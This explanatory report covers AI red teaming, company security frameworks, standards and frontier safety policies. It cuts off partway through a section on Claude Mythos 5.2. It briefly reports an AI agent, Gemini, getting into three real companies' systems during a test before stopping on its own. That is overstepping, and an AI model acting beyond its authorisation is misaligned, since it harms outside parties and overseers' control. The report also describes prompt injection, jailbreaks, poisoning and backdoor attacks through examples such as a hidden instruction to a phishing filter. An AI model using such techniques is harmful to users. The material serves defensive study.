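# Red Teaming in Industry Security Frameworks for AI and Its Link to Standards

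## What are AI red teaming, security frameworks and standards?

AI red teaming tests an AI system by having people or programs act as attackers, pursue a goal against the system, and report the weaknesses they find to its owner. A security framework is a published set of practices for protecting AI systems, which companies usually adopt voluntarily. A standard sets common terms, methods or requirements that a recognised body has agreed through a formal process. The three have developed together since about 2023. Most companies that publish AI security frameworks rely on red teaming within them, and standards bodies have begun to specify how red teams should work.

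### From war games to language models

Red teaming started as a war game. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Google's report *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI Systems* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) quotes a history that dates the term "red team" to the early 1960s, when the Pentagon tested strategic decisions using simulations from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with red representing the Soviet Union.

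Computer security took up the practice in the same decade. Time-sharing let several people use one computer at once, which put each user's data within reach of the others' programs. RAND researchers ran experiments for the government in bypassing the controls of early systems. According to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997), a panel under the consultant James P. Anderson told the US Air Force in October 1972 that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to defeat an existing system's security. The panel thought that patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile, so it proposed a new design with the security functions gathered into a small core of software.

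By the 1980s, the National Security Agency had red teams assessing classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues. AI developers borrowed the term much later. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates OpenAI's use of outside red teamers to the launch of its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In 2023, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

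### One email assistant, five kinds of test

Suppose a company sells an email assistant. A language model reads incoming mail, summarises it, drafts replies and, with the user's permission, sends them. The product also includes ordinary software, such as a login page, a mail server and a store of attachments.

A red team starts with a goal, such as getting a confidential contract out of a manager's mailbox, and may take any route that the agreed rules allow. It might send the manager an email containing instructions meant for the model, or trick an employee into giving up a password. Fabian and Crisp call this end-to-end adversarial simulation. They reserve the term adversarial testing for the narrower practice of trying hostile inputs on one part of the system. An engineer doing adversarial testing might run ten thousand hostile emails against the model alone and count the bad replies, but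 the count would not show whether any of those emails would have helped a thief get the contract.

Penetration testing overlaps a good deal with red teaming. In a penetration test, authorised testers look for ways around the security features of a defined target, such as an AI assistant's login page, and list what they find. A red team imitates a particular adversary and also tests whether the defenders notice and respond.

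A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as how convincing a phishing email it can write, and doesn't require anyone to attack the company. An audit compares evidence with stated criteria. For example, it might check whether the company tested the assistant before release, recorded the findings and fixed them, as its own policy requires. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from the older security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one can make people disclose less about vulnerabilities.

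### A loosely used word

Few people in the field keep to these distinctions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, conceded that year that there was "a lack of clarity" about the term. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) offers a definition and then describes one exercise from each founder (in Google's case, from its laboratory DeepMind):

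- Microsoft had more than 20 in-house specialists explore the raw GPT-4 model, then more than 50 test the Bing Chat product in weekly rounds.
- OpenAI recruited 41 outside experts, in fields from law to nuclear risk, to probe early versions of GPT-4.
- Google DeepMind used one language model to write about 500,000 questions meant to draw offensive replies from another, and a third program to score the replies.
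- Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who assessed whether its model could help someone cause biological harm.

All four are called red teaming. As Fabian and Crisp use the terms, DeepMind's exercise was adversarial testing, and Anthropic's was closer to a capability evaluation.

Practitioners also define red teaming differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' systems described it as simulated attack, while a risk manager described it as checking in advance that a model will not produce harmful content. One tester worked through an assigned list of keywords and had no broader goal to discuss. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for evaluating the security of AI systems, however, treats "red teaming, or adversarial testing" as a single legal requirement.

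Feffer and colleagues think the term "red teaming" covers too much, and that using it to answer every worry about a model verges on "security theater". Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has become too narrow, shrinking from questioning a whole plan to looking for flaws in models. Both can be right, and there is some evidence for the second criticism. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but such a complete gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

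The term "red teaming" had a broad meaning before people applied it to AI. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams, alongside people who play the enemy.

Loose usage does little harm in conversation, but it matters when a document requires "red teaming". If a contract obliges the seller of the email assistant to red-team it before release, the seller could pay specialists to spend three months trying to get at that confidential contract, or have a few temporary workers spend an afternoon testing the assistant with a list of rude words. Either would arguably satisfy the text. The best-known official definition, in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, does not settle the matter. It described red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system,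 mostly through dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Feffer and colleagues point out that this leaves open who should take part, what resources they should have, and how anyone should report and manage the risks they find. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but nearly the same wording appears in the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US standards agency NIST published two months later.

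Red teaming requirements could be made broader or more specific. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks from AI foundation models* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that advised the UK government to require risk management as a whole rather than build mandates around one method. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for each exercise, including which version of the model the team will test, which threat it will imitate, how much time and computing power it will have, and what will count as success. A requirement that fixed those answers would rule out a cursory exercise, such as an afternoon of testing with a word list.

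### Security and safety

Security means protecting a system from attackers, while safety means preventing harm from the system's outputs or actions. If a thief uses the email assistant to steal the contract, that is a security failure. A red team that thinks only about attackers could miss a safety failure, such as the assistant attaching the contract to a message for the wrong customer even though no attacker is involved.

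The difference affects who should be on the team. Sinha and colleagues observe that cybersecurity red teams mostly worry about harm to an organisation, such as lost money or reputation, while AI systems can also harm people with no connection to it. They recommend consulting psychologists where a system might affect mental health, and chemists or virologists where it might help someone build a weapon.

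Misuse of AI is both a security and a safety problem. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker wants to make a system unavailable, corrupt its results or obtain private information. For generative AI, their NIST taxonomy adds misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system. Someone who manipulates the email assistant into writing scam messages is attacking the system, but the victims are the people who receive the scams. Companies therefore have reason to test their safeguards against harmful use as a security team would, by trying to get past them.

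### The main attacks

Six kinds of attack come up throughout the literature on AI security.

- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes, such as an incoming email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.
- Jailbreak: a user prompts a model in a way that gets past its safeguards, so that it produces something it would normally refuse.
- Data poisoning: an attacker adds to or alters the data that a model learns from, in order to change how it behaves later.
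- Backdoor: an attacker plants a hidden behaviour in a model, which appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.
- Training-data extraction: an attacker questions a model until it reproduces text from its training data, such as passwords or home addresses.
- Model theft: an attacker copies the model's files, or collects enough of its answers to build an imitation.

The categories overlap, since poisoned data is one way to create a backdoor. Terms also vary. NIST's glossary calls the first attack indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from the direct kind, which the user types in. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it cannot reliably tell the text of an email from an instruction.

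Fabian and Crisp cite research in which controlling 0.01% of a dataset was enough to poison a model, and other work that recovered people's contact details from a model whose training data had included them only once. But they expected most real attacks on AI systems to use ordinary methods. For example, the easiest way to steal a model may be to send an engineer a phishing email and copy the files.

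### From company practice to law

Advice about red teaming appears in documents of very different force. The table runs from the least binding to the most.

| Document | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | One company, for its own staff | Whatever its managers decide |
| Industry framework | A company or industry body, for others to adopt | No legal penalty in itself, perhaps some loss of trust |
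| Government guidance | A public agency, such as NIST | No penalty in itself, though public buyers may insist on it |
| Technical specification | An expert committee of a standards body, on a subject not yet settled enough for a full standard | No penalty unless a contract or rule cites it |
| International standard | Expert committees, with a vote of national standards bodies | No penalty unless a contract or rule cites it, but customers may want a certificate |
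| Harmonised European standard | A European standards organisation, at the European Commission's request | The company has to show in some other way that it meets the law |
| Law | A legislature, or an agency with powers from one | Fines, orders, or exclusion from the market |

An international standard from ISO and IEC, the two bodies behind most international work on AI standards, is as voluntary as Google's framework until a law or a customer requires it. The same is true of official guidance such as the NIST report, which includes a note that it is voluntary and lacks the force of law. Many specifications are also voluntary. ISO/IEC (2025) published an overview of AI testing as a technical specification in November 2025, and the overview's catalogue entry does not link it to any directive or regulation.

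ISO/IEC is developing a specification for AI red teaming. Its entry for the project (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes guidance on planning and carrying out red-team assessments of AI systems, with definitions and terminology in scope. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), the project record from the German standards body DIN, gives April 2025 as the start date. Until the committee publishes the specification, a contract that requires "red teaming" cannot take a finished definition from it.

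Harmonised European standards work differently because they are tied to a law. The law sets requirements for a product, and the standard gives a detailed way to meet them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it must then prove for itself that it meets those requirements.

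### Who checks

Conformity assessment checks whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard's requirements. A company can do this itself. For example, the seller of the email assistant can compare its own work with the requirements and sign a declaration. Self-assessment is cheap and the seller knows the system best, but the seller also has an interest in finding that the system conforms.

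A customer can also do the checking. A bank considering the assistant might have its own security staff or hired assessors test it, and refuse to sign until the seller fixes what they find. The bank has good reason to be strict, but its results usually stay private, so the next customer has to start again.

An independent body with no stake in the product or the purchase can also assess the company and issue a certificate that any buyer can consult. The company under assessment normally pays the fee, which is one reason accreditation bodies exist to check the certifiers. Standards texts call assessment by the company itself first-party, assessment by the buyer second-party, and assessment by an independent body third-party.

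A certificate covers only what the standard requires, however independent the assessor. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), published by SGS, a company that sells testing services, presents ISO/IEC 42001 as the foundational standard for AI management systems, the way organisations run their AI work. The seller of the email assistant could hold a certificate against that standard, and its product could still let a competent attacker steal the contract in the manager's mailbox.

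## What does red teaming do inside company security frameworks?

Companies rely on red teams to find out whether an attack would succeed, which a certificate does not establish. Within company security frameworks, red teams supply findings that other teams have to turn into alarms, fixes and repeat tests. Google has described this process in enough detail to trace a single finding from start to finish.

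### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google announced the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) on 8 June 2023. It drew on practices it already used for ordinary software, such as reviewing and testing code and controlling where components come from. SAIF has six elements:

1. Foundations: extend existing protections, such as access controls, to AI systems and adapt them to new attacks.
2. Detection and response: monitor what goes into and comes out of generative AI systems, and use intelligence about attackers to anticipate them.
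3. Automated defences: use AI to respond to incidents faster and on a larger scale.
4. Consistent controls: give every AI application in the organisation the same protections.
5. Adaptation: keep testing the defences, and change them in response to incidents and feedback.
6. Business context: assess what a failure would do to the work that surrounds the AI system.

Google's Secure AI Framework places red-team exercises under adaptation, one of its six elements. In the announcement, Google wrote that organisations "can also conduct regular red team exercises", which makes the exercises optional. In the implementation guide, *Secure AI Framework Approach*, Google instructs organisations to conduct them, as the first of four practices under adaptation. The last practice is a feedback loop. When a red team finds a way to misuse a system, the organisation should repair that fault and also use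 the finding to improve its defences generally. Google adds that the six elements are not steps to take in order.

### What Google's red team set out to do

In July 2023, Fabian and Crisp listed four goals for Google's red team. The team assesses how simulated attacks would affect users and products, and looks for ways to make both more resilient. It tries to get around new AI defences. It helps Google's defenders notice attacks earlier and practise responding to them. It also explains the main risks to developers and makes the case for spending on security, but declaring a product safe is not one of its goals.

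Researchers have published hundreds of papers on attacking AI, too many for any team to try, and some of the attacks work only in a laboratory. An attack that does little harm to a standalone model can be catastrophic when the model is part of a product with access to private data. Fabian and Crisp's team at Google therefore chooses its exercises using threat intelligence, which is information about what real attackers are doing. It gets this from Google's Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant, a security firm Google owns. Google DeepMind contributes research on the latest attacks.

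Fabian and Crisp picked six classes of attack as the most realistic, based on this evidence and Google's own experience. Most are familiar from the general literature, but the list adds the adversarial example, an input altered, often in a way that a person would not notice, to make a model give the wrong output.

| Class | What the attacker needs | Fabian and Crisp's example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | A way to put text in front of the model | A student adds a command to a sentence, and an AI grammar checker marks the sentence correct |
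| Training-data extraction | The ability to query the model | An autocomplete tool that learned from private email reveals that a colleague is job-hunting |
| Backdoor | Access to the model, or a way to get others to download an altered one | A student retrains an essay grader to give top marks to any essay containing a chosen word |
| Adversarial example | A way to submit inputs, and often a similar model to practise on | A website accepts an altered photo of an ordinary person as a celebrity's |
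| Data poisoning | Access to the training data, or to web pages that the developer will collect | A student plants the chosen word in the best-graded training essays, with the same result |
| Exfiltration | Access to the model's files, or a large number of its answers | A rival stores the answers of a paid service and trains an imitation on them |

Both attacks on the essay grader lead to the same undeserved marks, but they need different fixes. The first student succeeded because the developers forgot to restrict access to the model, and the second because the developers left the training data open.

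Fabian and Crisp conclude that ordinary security measures, such as locking down systems and models, do much to prevent poisoning and backdoors, and that defenders can detect many attacks on AI in the same way as any other intrusion. Prompt attacks are harder to defend against and may need several layers of defence. They consider traditional red teams a good starting point, but say these teams benefit from working with AI specialists because the attacks quickly become complex. They concede that some findings "may not have simple fixes".

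In its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Google treats red teaming as "only one tool in the SAIF toolbox", to use alongside penetration testing, vulnerability management, quality assurance, security auditing and secure development practices. This is partly because a red team follows only a few routes to a few goals, and its time is expensive. The Google white paper *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande) notes that automatic scanning for known weaknesses frees red teams to work on novel attacks.

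### One finding, from scenario to retest

In one of Fabian and Crisp's scenarios, a webmail service uses a general-purpose language model to label each incoming email as phishing or legitimate. A phisher adds a paragraph, invisible to the recipient, that tells the model to answer "legitimate". If the model follows this instruction, the email arrives without a warning. The phisher doesn't need to know the details of the filter and loses nothing if the trick fails.

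Fabian and Crisp end the scenario there, but Google's other guidance suggests what should happen next. The filter is an example of SAIF's automated defences because the company uses AI to counter an attack, but attackers can now try to deceive the filter as well.

**Choosing the scenario.** The company first has to decide how much a missed phishing email matters in its business context. Google's guide recommends an inventory of AI models with a risk profile for each use, and stronger protection where mistakes could significantly affect people's lives. Threat intelligence, part of detection and response, then helps the red team judge whether real attackers would try the trick. The scenario was hypothetical in 2023, but Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a closely similar real case, in which a criminal group, UNC6780, used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants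 and security scanners built on language models.

Running the attack comes under adaptation. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that Google's red teamers attack synthetic accounts they create, so they never touch real customers' data. Fabian and Rosenblatt also compare attacking AI to social engineering, the practice of talking people into mistakes, because the result varies from one attempt to the next. The red team would therefore send the email many times and record how often the filter cleared it.

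The exercise also tests detection and response by showing whether anyone noticed the attack. An alert might go off when an email contains text that its reader cannot see, or when the model clears a message that an older filter would have stopped. Google's red team keeps a detailed log of its activity, and after an exercise the defenders compare it with what they detected. The company could find both that an attacker can fool its filter and that its monitoring system missed the attack, and each problem needs its own fix.

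Google's announcement puts the most obvious fix under foundations. It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form, and suggests adapting the same remedy of cleaning and limiting the input. Here, that means removing invisible text before the model reads the email. Grzelak and colleagues like this kind of filter because it follows fixed rules, so engineers can test it separately and get the same result every time. They also suggest having a second model judge the first one's answers, but caution that hostile text can pass through the first model and mislead the second. If other products use the same model to read outside text, consistent controls would extend the fix to them.

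Stripping out invisible text would block one form of the attack, but the model could still treat visible text in the email as an instruction. The company might also fine-tune the model on examples of the attack, which Google counts as adaptation. Neither fix guarantees that a differently worded email will fail.

**Retesting** is also part of adaptation. Grzelak and colleagues describe red-team findings guiding the vulnerability management team as it builds automatic tests for the new weakness. The number of times those tests run matters a great deal. If the repair has cut the trick's success rate to one attempt in twenty, ten independent attempts would all fail about 60% of the time, and the company could easily conclude that the problem had gone. It would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even a thorough retest covers only the emails that the testers thought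 of, which is why Fabian and Crisp recommend trying new techniques on systems that the team has already tested.

### SAIF since 2023

Google still lists SAIF's original six elements, but it has added a more detailed risk map and given SAIF material to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, by Curry and Beanish, describes the map as it stood in December 2025. The map divides an AI system into data, infrastructure, model and application, assigns 15 risks to these parts, and matches each risk to controls.

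Red teaming is now a control in its own right, with a more prominent place than the optional exercises of 2023. Curry and Beanish group it with vulnerability management, threat detection and incident response as "assurance controls", which apply throughout an AI system's life. However, they define it as "self-driven" attacks on AI infrastructure and products, so the company chooses and runs its own test. For customers, they recommend Mandiant's red-team assessments and a Google product for "virtual red teaming", which runs millions of simulated attacks against a digital copy of a customer's cloud systems. This stretches the term again, since nobody attacks the real system. Google has a commercial interest in both recommendations.

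Google has also extended the map to AI agents, systems that use software tools to take actions for a user. Its *Focus on Agents* concentrates on two risks, the disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions". The risk of disclosure grows when an agent can read a user's email and files. Rogue actions can be accidents, such as emailing private information to the wrong contact named Mike, or the result of an attack. In one example, an instruction in a calendar invitation causes the agent to open the front door when the user later says an unrelated word.

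Google matches these risks with three controls:

- User control: the agent gets approval before it changes the user's data or acts on the user's behalf.
- Permissions: the agent has access only to the tools and information that the task needs.
- Observability: logs record the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning so that people can check them.

Agents can do more harm than the filter in the phishing example, which mislabels one message when hidden text deceives it. Grzelak and colleagues warn that an agent managing someone's email could forward confidential messages or delete important ones. They argue that testing each part separately cannot show that the whole system is secure, because some weaknesses appear only when the parts interact. A red team would have to find out whether the agent can be induced to send a message without approval, and whether someone could tell from the log afterwards.

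Fabian and Rosenblatt reach a similar view from Google's experience, writing that the "vast majority" of AI security issues appear only once a model is part of a product and able to act. Google's red team starts an exercise by defining an attacker, the attacker's abilities and a goal. The team may target only systems that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages, and may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone. Afterwards, it writes up the attack as a narrative for the teams responsible.

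Google's red team is now building an AI attacker. *KI gegen KI*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator about a 2026 briefing by Fabian, describes the team automating single steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance, and adding a new module after each exercise. Defenders need to find out whether they can tell a hostile agent from an employee's legitimate one and respond in time without waiting for a person. Automation also makes the rules of an exercise harder to enforce. According to the same article, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during an external test in May 2026 before stopping on its own. Google gives agents only minimal permissions in its internal penetration tests.

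### How Microsoft and Cisco differ

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The pace was rising by then, and DIGIT, a technology news site, put the number of operations in 2024 at 67.

Microsoft's team defines its job more broadly than Google's. Bullwinkel and colleagues record each finding as a system, an actor, the actor's methods, a weakness and an impact, and the actor need not be an attacker. The actor was a chatbot user in distress in one operation and an ordinary user of an image generator in another. To imitate the second user, the team asked for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their sex, then counted the men and women in 50 images per prompt. Bullwinkel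 and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone works to extract it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker.

The red team considers what the system can do and where people will use it, picks a harmful outcome, and then looks for ways it could happen. This saves effort because a small model that cannot understand encoded messages does not need to be tested with encoded attacks. It also leads the team to look for flaws in ordinary software. In one video-processing product, testers found that an outdated component could let an attacker reach internal resources. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Company red teaming can therefore cover more than the published research that Sinha and colleagues reviewed.

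Microsoft built PyRIT, an open-source tool that automates attacks, to keep up with the number of products. PyRIT supplies collections of prompts, rewrites them in different forms, runs known attack strategies and scores the replies. Repeating an attack many times also lets testers estimate how often it works. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not want PyRIT to replace people. A model can recognise hate speech in a reply, but it is less reliable at judging dangerous advice in medicine or chemistry, and the team has brought in specialists for such cases.

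In September 2026, IT Brief Australia reported on RAMPART, a Microsoft tool that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, a July 2026 announcement, Microsoft argues that no single internal team has all the languages, regional knowledge and technical skills that red teaming needs. Microsoft gave unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories and began recruiting outside specialists to join its exercises.

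Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and product teams develop the remedies. This keeps the testers from evaluating their own repairs, but the usefulness of a finding then depends on how the product team responds. For the Phi-3 language models, the teams went through repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call break-fix cycles. They prefer these cycles to a single exercise partly because a repair can create a new weakness.

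The networking and security company Cisco puts more weight on who is responsible. *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, a September 2026 update to Cisco's AI security framework, advises organisations to name accountable owners and decide what evidence they require before giving an agent access to important systems. It also recommends keeping a record of every security violation, even when someone has fully reversed the damage. A red team could use this record to check whether old failures have returned.

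### What the frameworks leave open

These companies say much more about how to attack a system than about what a finding obliges anyone to do.

Google does not state an interval for its "regular" exercises, and Fabian and Crisp's advice to revisit old targets depends on someone discovering a new technique. Recent advice favours continuous testing. Mandiant recommends it for models and agents, according to Techzine's *Google Cloud expands its AI security capabilities through Wiz integration* (2026), and Microsoft says that oversight has to move beyond pre-release reviews. "Continuous" testing is not necessarily stricter than "regular" testing, because a company could meet the description by running last year's attacks every night. Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for organisations using SAIF, includes a question on whether they perform adversarial testing and training, but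 a firm that had done only a little of each could truthfully answer yes.

Deciding when to stop is harder. Bullwinkel and colleagues would continue the break-fix cycle until a system is "robust to a wide range of attacks", but they set no numerical threshold and don't say who decides. They also offer an economic test, in which a defender tries to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain. This could tell a team when it has done enough, but the attacker's costs and gains are hard to estimate. The phishing filter would struggle to pass the test, since adding a hidden paragraph to an email costs almost nothing. Cisco's approach at least gives the decision to an accountable owner, though each organisation still has to choose that person and decide what evidence to use.

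The most consequential gap is the lack of a clear rule on whether an unfixed finding should block a release. Google's security, privacy and legal teams review products before launch, according to Curry and Beanish, and the matching SAIF control requires products to meet "established security and privacy requirements", which each company using SAIF sets for itself. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, part of a voluntary international reporting scheme, describes red teaming as one of several exercises that inform decisions about whether to deploy a system. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that a central process verifies before release that risks "have been appropriately addressed", but an accountable person could interpret "appropriately" strictly or leniently.

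A ban on releasing products with unresolved findings would be unworkable for many AI systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a language model given untrusted input can produce any output. On that assumption, no repair would clear an email assistant for release under such a ban, because it has to read messages from other people, which are untrusted input. Microsoft took a middle course with a feature that lets its Copilot assistant browse the web. It says its team tested realistic attacks, added several layers of defence, and then released the feature as a preview with user controls.

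A workable rule would have to define how much risk may remain after other measures, and who may accept it. SAIF includes a control for monitoring this remaining risk, but lets each organisation set the limit. Some AI developers have set such limits in separate policies, which specify the safeguards a model must have if it has particular dangerous capabilities.

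## How do frontier safety frameworks use red teaming to judge safeguards?

Frontier safety frameworks are policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. They cover the most capable models and the most severe harms, such as help with building a biological weapon. Under these frameworks, a red team attacks safeguards that the developer has already said the model needs, and the result should help the developer decide whether to release the model. By contrast, if a red team fools a phishing filter under a security framework, the company learns about a flaw and can still launch the filter.

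METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish such frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

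### From a named risk to a release decision

The reasoning has five steps:

1. Name a severe risk. The developer works out who might cause great harm with a model and how, for example a small group trying to make a known biological weapon.
2. Set a capability threshold, meaning an ability that would make the harm much more likely. One example is the ability to guide people with an undergraduate science education through the work.
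3. Test whether the model has that ability.
4. If it does, add safeguards.
5. Red-team the safeguards, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes two assessments, one of the model's capabilities and one of its safeguards. These require different versions of the model. Testers measuring capabilities may use a version with less training to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. To test the safeguards, they have to attack the system that the public will use.

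Companies have settled on broadly similar thresholds for cyberattacks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Most concern a model that could greatly help someone with little expertise carry out a sophisticated attack, or one that could carry out an attack from start to finish by itself. The details vary, however, with Amazon's threshold referring to a moderately skilled attacker who uses the model to find and exploit valuable new vulnerabilities, and one of Meta's to an automated break-in at a well-protected company. Several companies also describe the amount of help with words such as "significant" or "meaningful", and the Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves what these mean. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

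Capability tests can also underestimate a model. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, though it thought a large underestimate was unlikely. Underestimates matter more than ordinary testing mistakes because a model wrongly judged to be below the threshold never reaches the last two steps.

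Once a model crosses a threshold, developers usually combine several safeguards. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, restrict who may use it, and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. Training alone is fragile, and the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to undo the refusal training.

Red teams test these layers separately, to find out which one is weak, and then together. Testers may be employees, hired specialists, or members of the public competing for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect a real attacker to have, sometimes including the model's files. If testers with that access fail, the developer has more reason to expect that ordinary attackers will fail too.

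Developers cannot tell from a failed attack how much risk remains. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to estimate this by combining the effort needed to get past the safeguards with expert opinion about how many people would make that effort. Suppose that 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model, and that a red team needs 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. If 2% of those people have the skill and patience for 100 hours of work, about 20 might succeed. If a better red team then finds a universal jailbreak in ten hours, and 15% of those people would work that long, the estimate rises to 150, although the safeguards have not changed. Both estimates assume that everyone works alone, so they could be too low if one person publishes a jailbreak that the others can use.

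### What would stop a release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares twelve published policies, all of which include safeguards for deployment. Nine include capability thresholds and nine include conditions for halting deployment, but only eight include both. Without both, a dangerous test result need not delay anything. The leading companies' policies have become less alike since the comparison was published.

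OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. As METR quotes it, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in one of these areas until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also requires safeguards during development for a "Critical" capability, one that creates a new kind of threat, whether or not it plans to release the model.

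OpenAI had to consider that second rule in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its then-unreleased model Astra. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described more urgent work on monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The threshold evidently affected what the company did, but it is harder to tell what safeguards would count as enough. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so there is no pass mark for a red team's result.

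Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), DeepMind has required a review of the safety case since September 2025 before it releases a model that has reached certain levels, and before large internal rollouts. A successful attack on the safeguards would weaken the case, but the reviewers would still have to decide whether that was enough to stop the launch.

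Anthropic's rule used to be stricter. From October 2024, its safeguards for any generally available model past the relevant threshold had to pass "intensive red-teaming". The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 allowed deployment if either the model was far enough below the thresholds or the company had put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

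Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues that the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic commits to delays only for a model that could automate AI research, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors or every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. In other situations, the company says it would "strongly consider" a pause, but no red-team result obliges it to pause.

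Anthropic's current policy contains one promise that a red team could check. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Testers could attack the old and new classifiers with equal effort and compare the results. The policy also lists red teaming and bug bounties among the ways Anthropic continually assesses the threat from jailbreaks.

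### Protecting the model's files

None of these safeguards would work if someone stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. A thief could run the model without any classifiers and train away its refusals. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared cover weight security.

The frameworks give less detail on how to prove that security works. In October 2024, Anthropic published explicitly non-binding plans to hire outside red teams and penetration testers, who would simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers. The plans also included placing fake weights in its systems as bait for intruders. For the more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic's current policy recommends security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but it does not specify a red-team test that a company must pass to show it has reached that level. OpenAI promises "appropriate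 security controls" during the development of a High-capability model. DeepMind's April 2026 update introduced a heightened security standard, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its model weights better. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's management had raised the company's own standard and chose to wait until the company met it, so the case doesn't show that a failed test would also delay training.

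### Claude Mythos 5.2 from threshold to release

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model. Fable is generally available, while Mythos has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity and is available mainly to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

One severe risk in Anthropic's policy is a new chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit from perhaps hundreds in the world.

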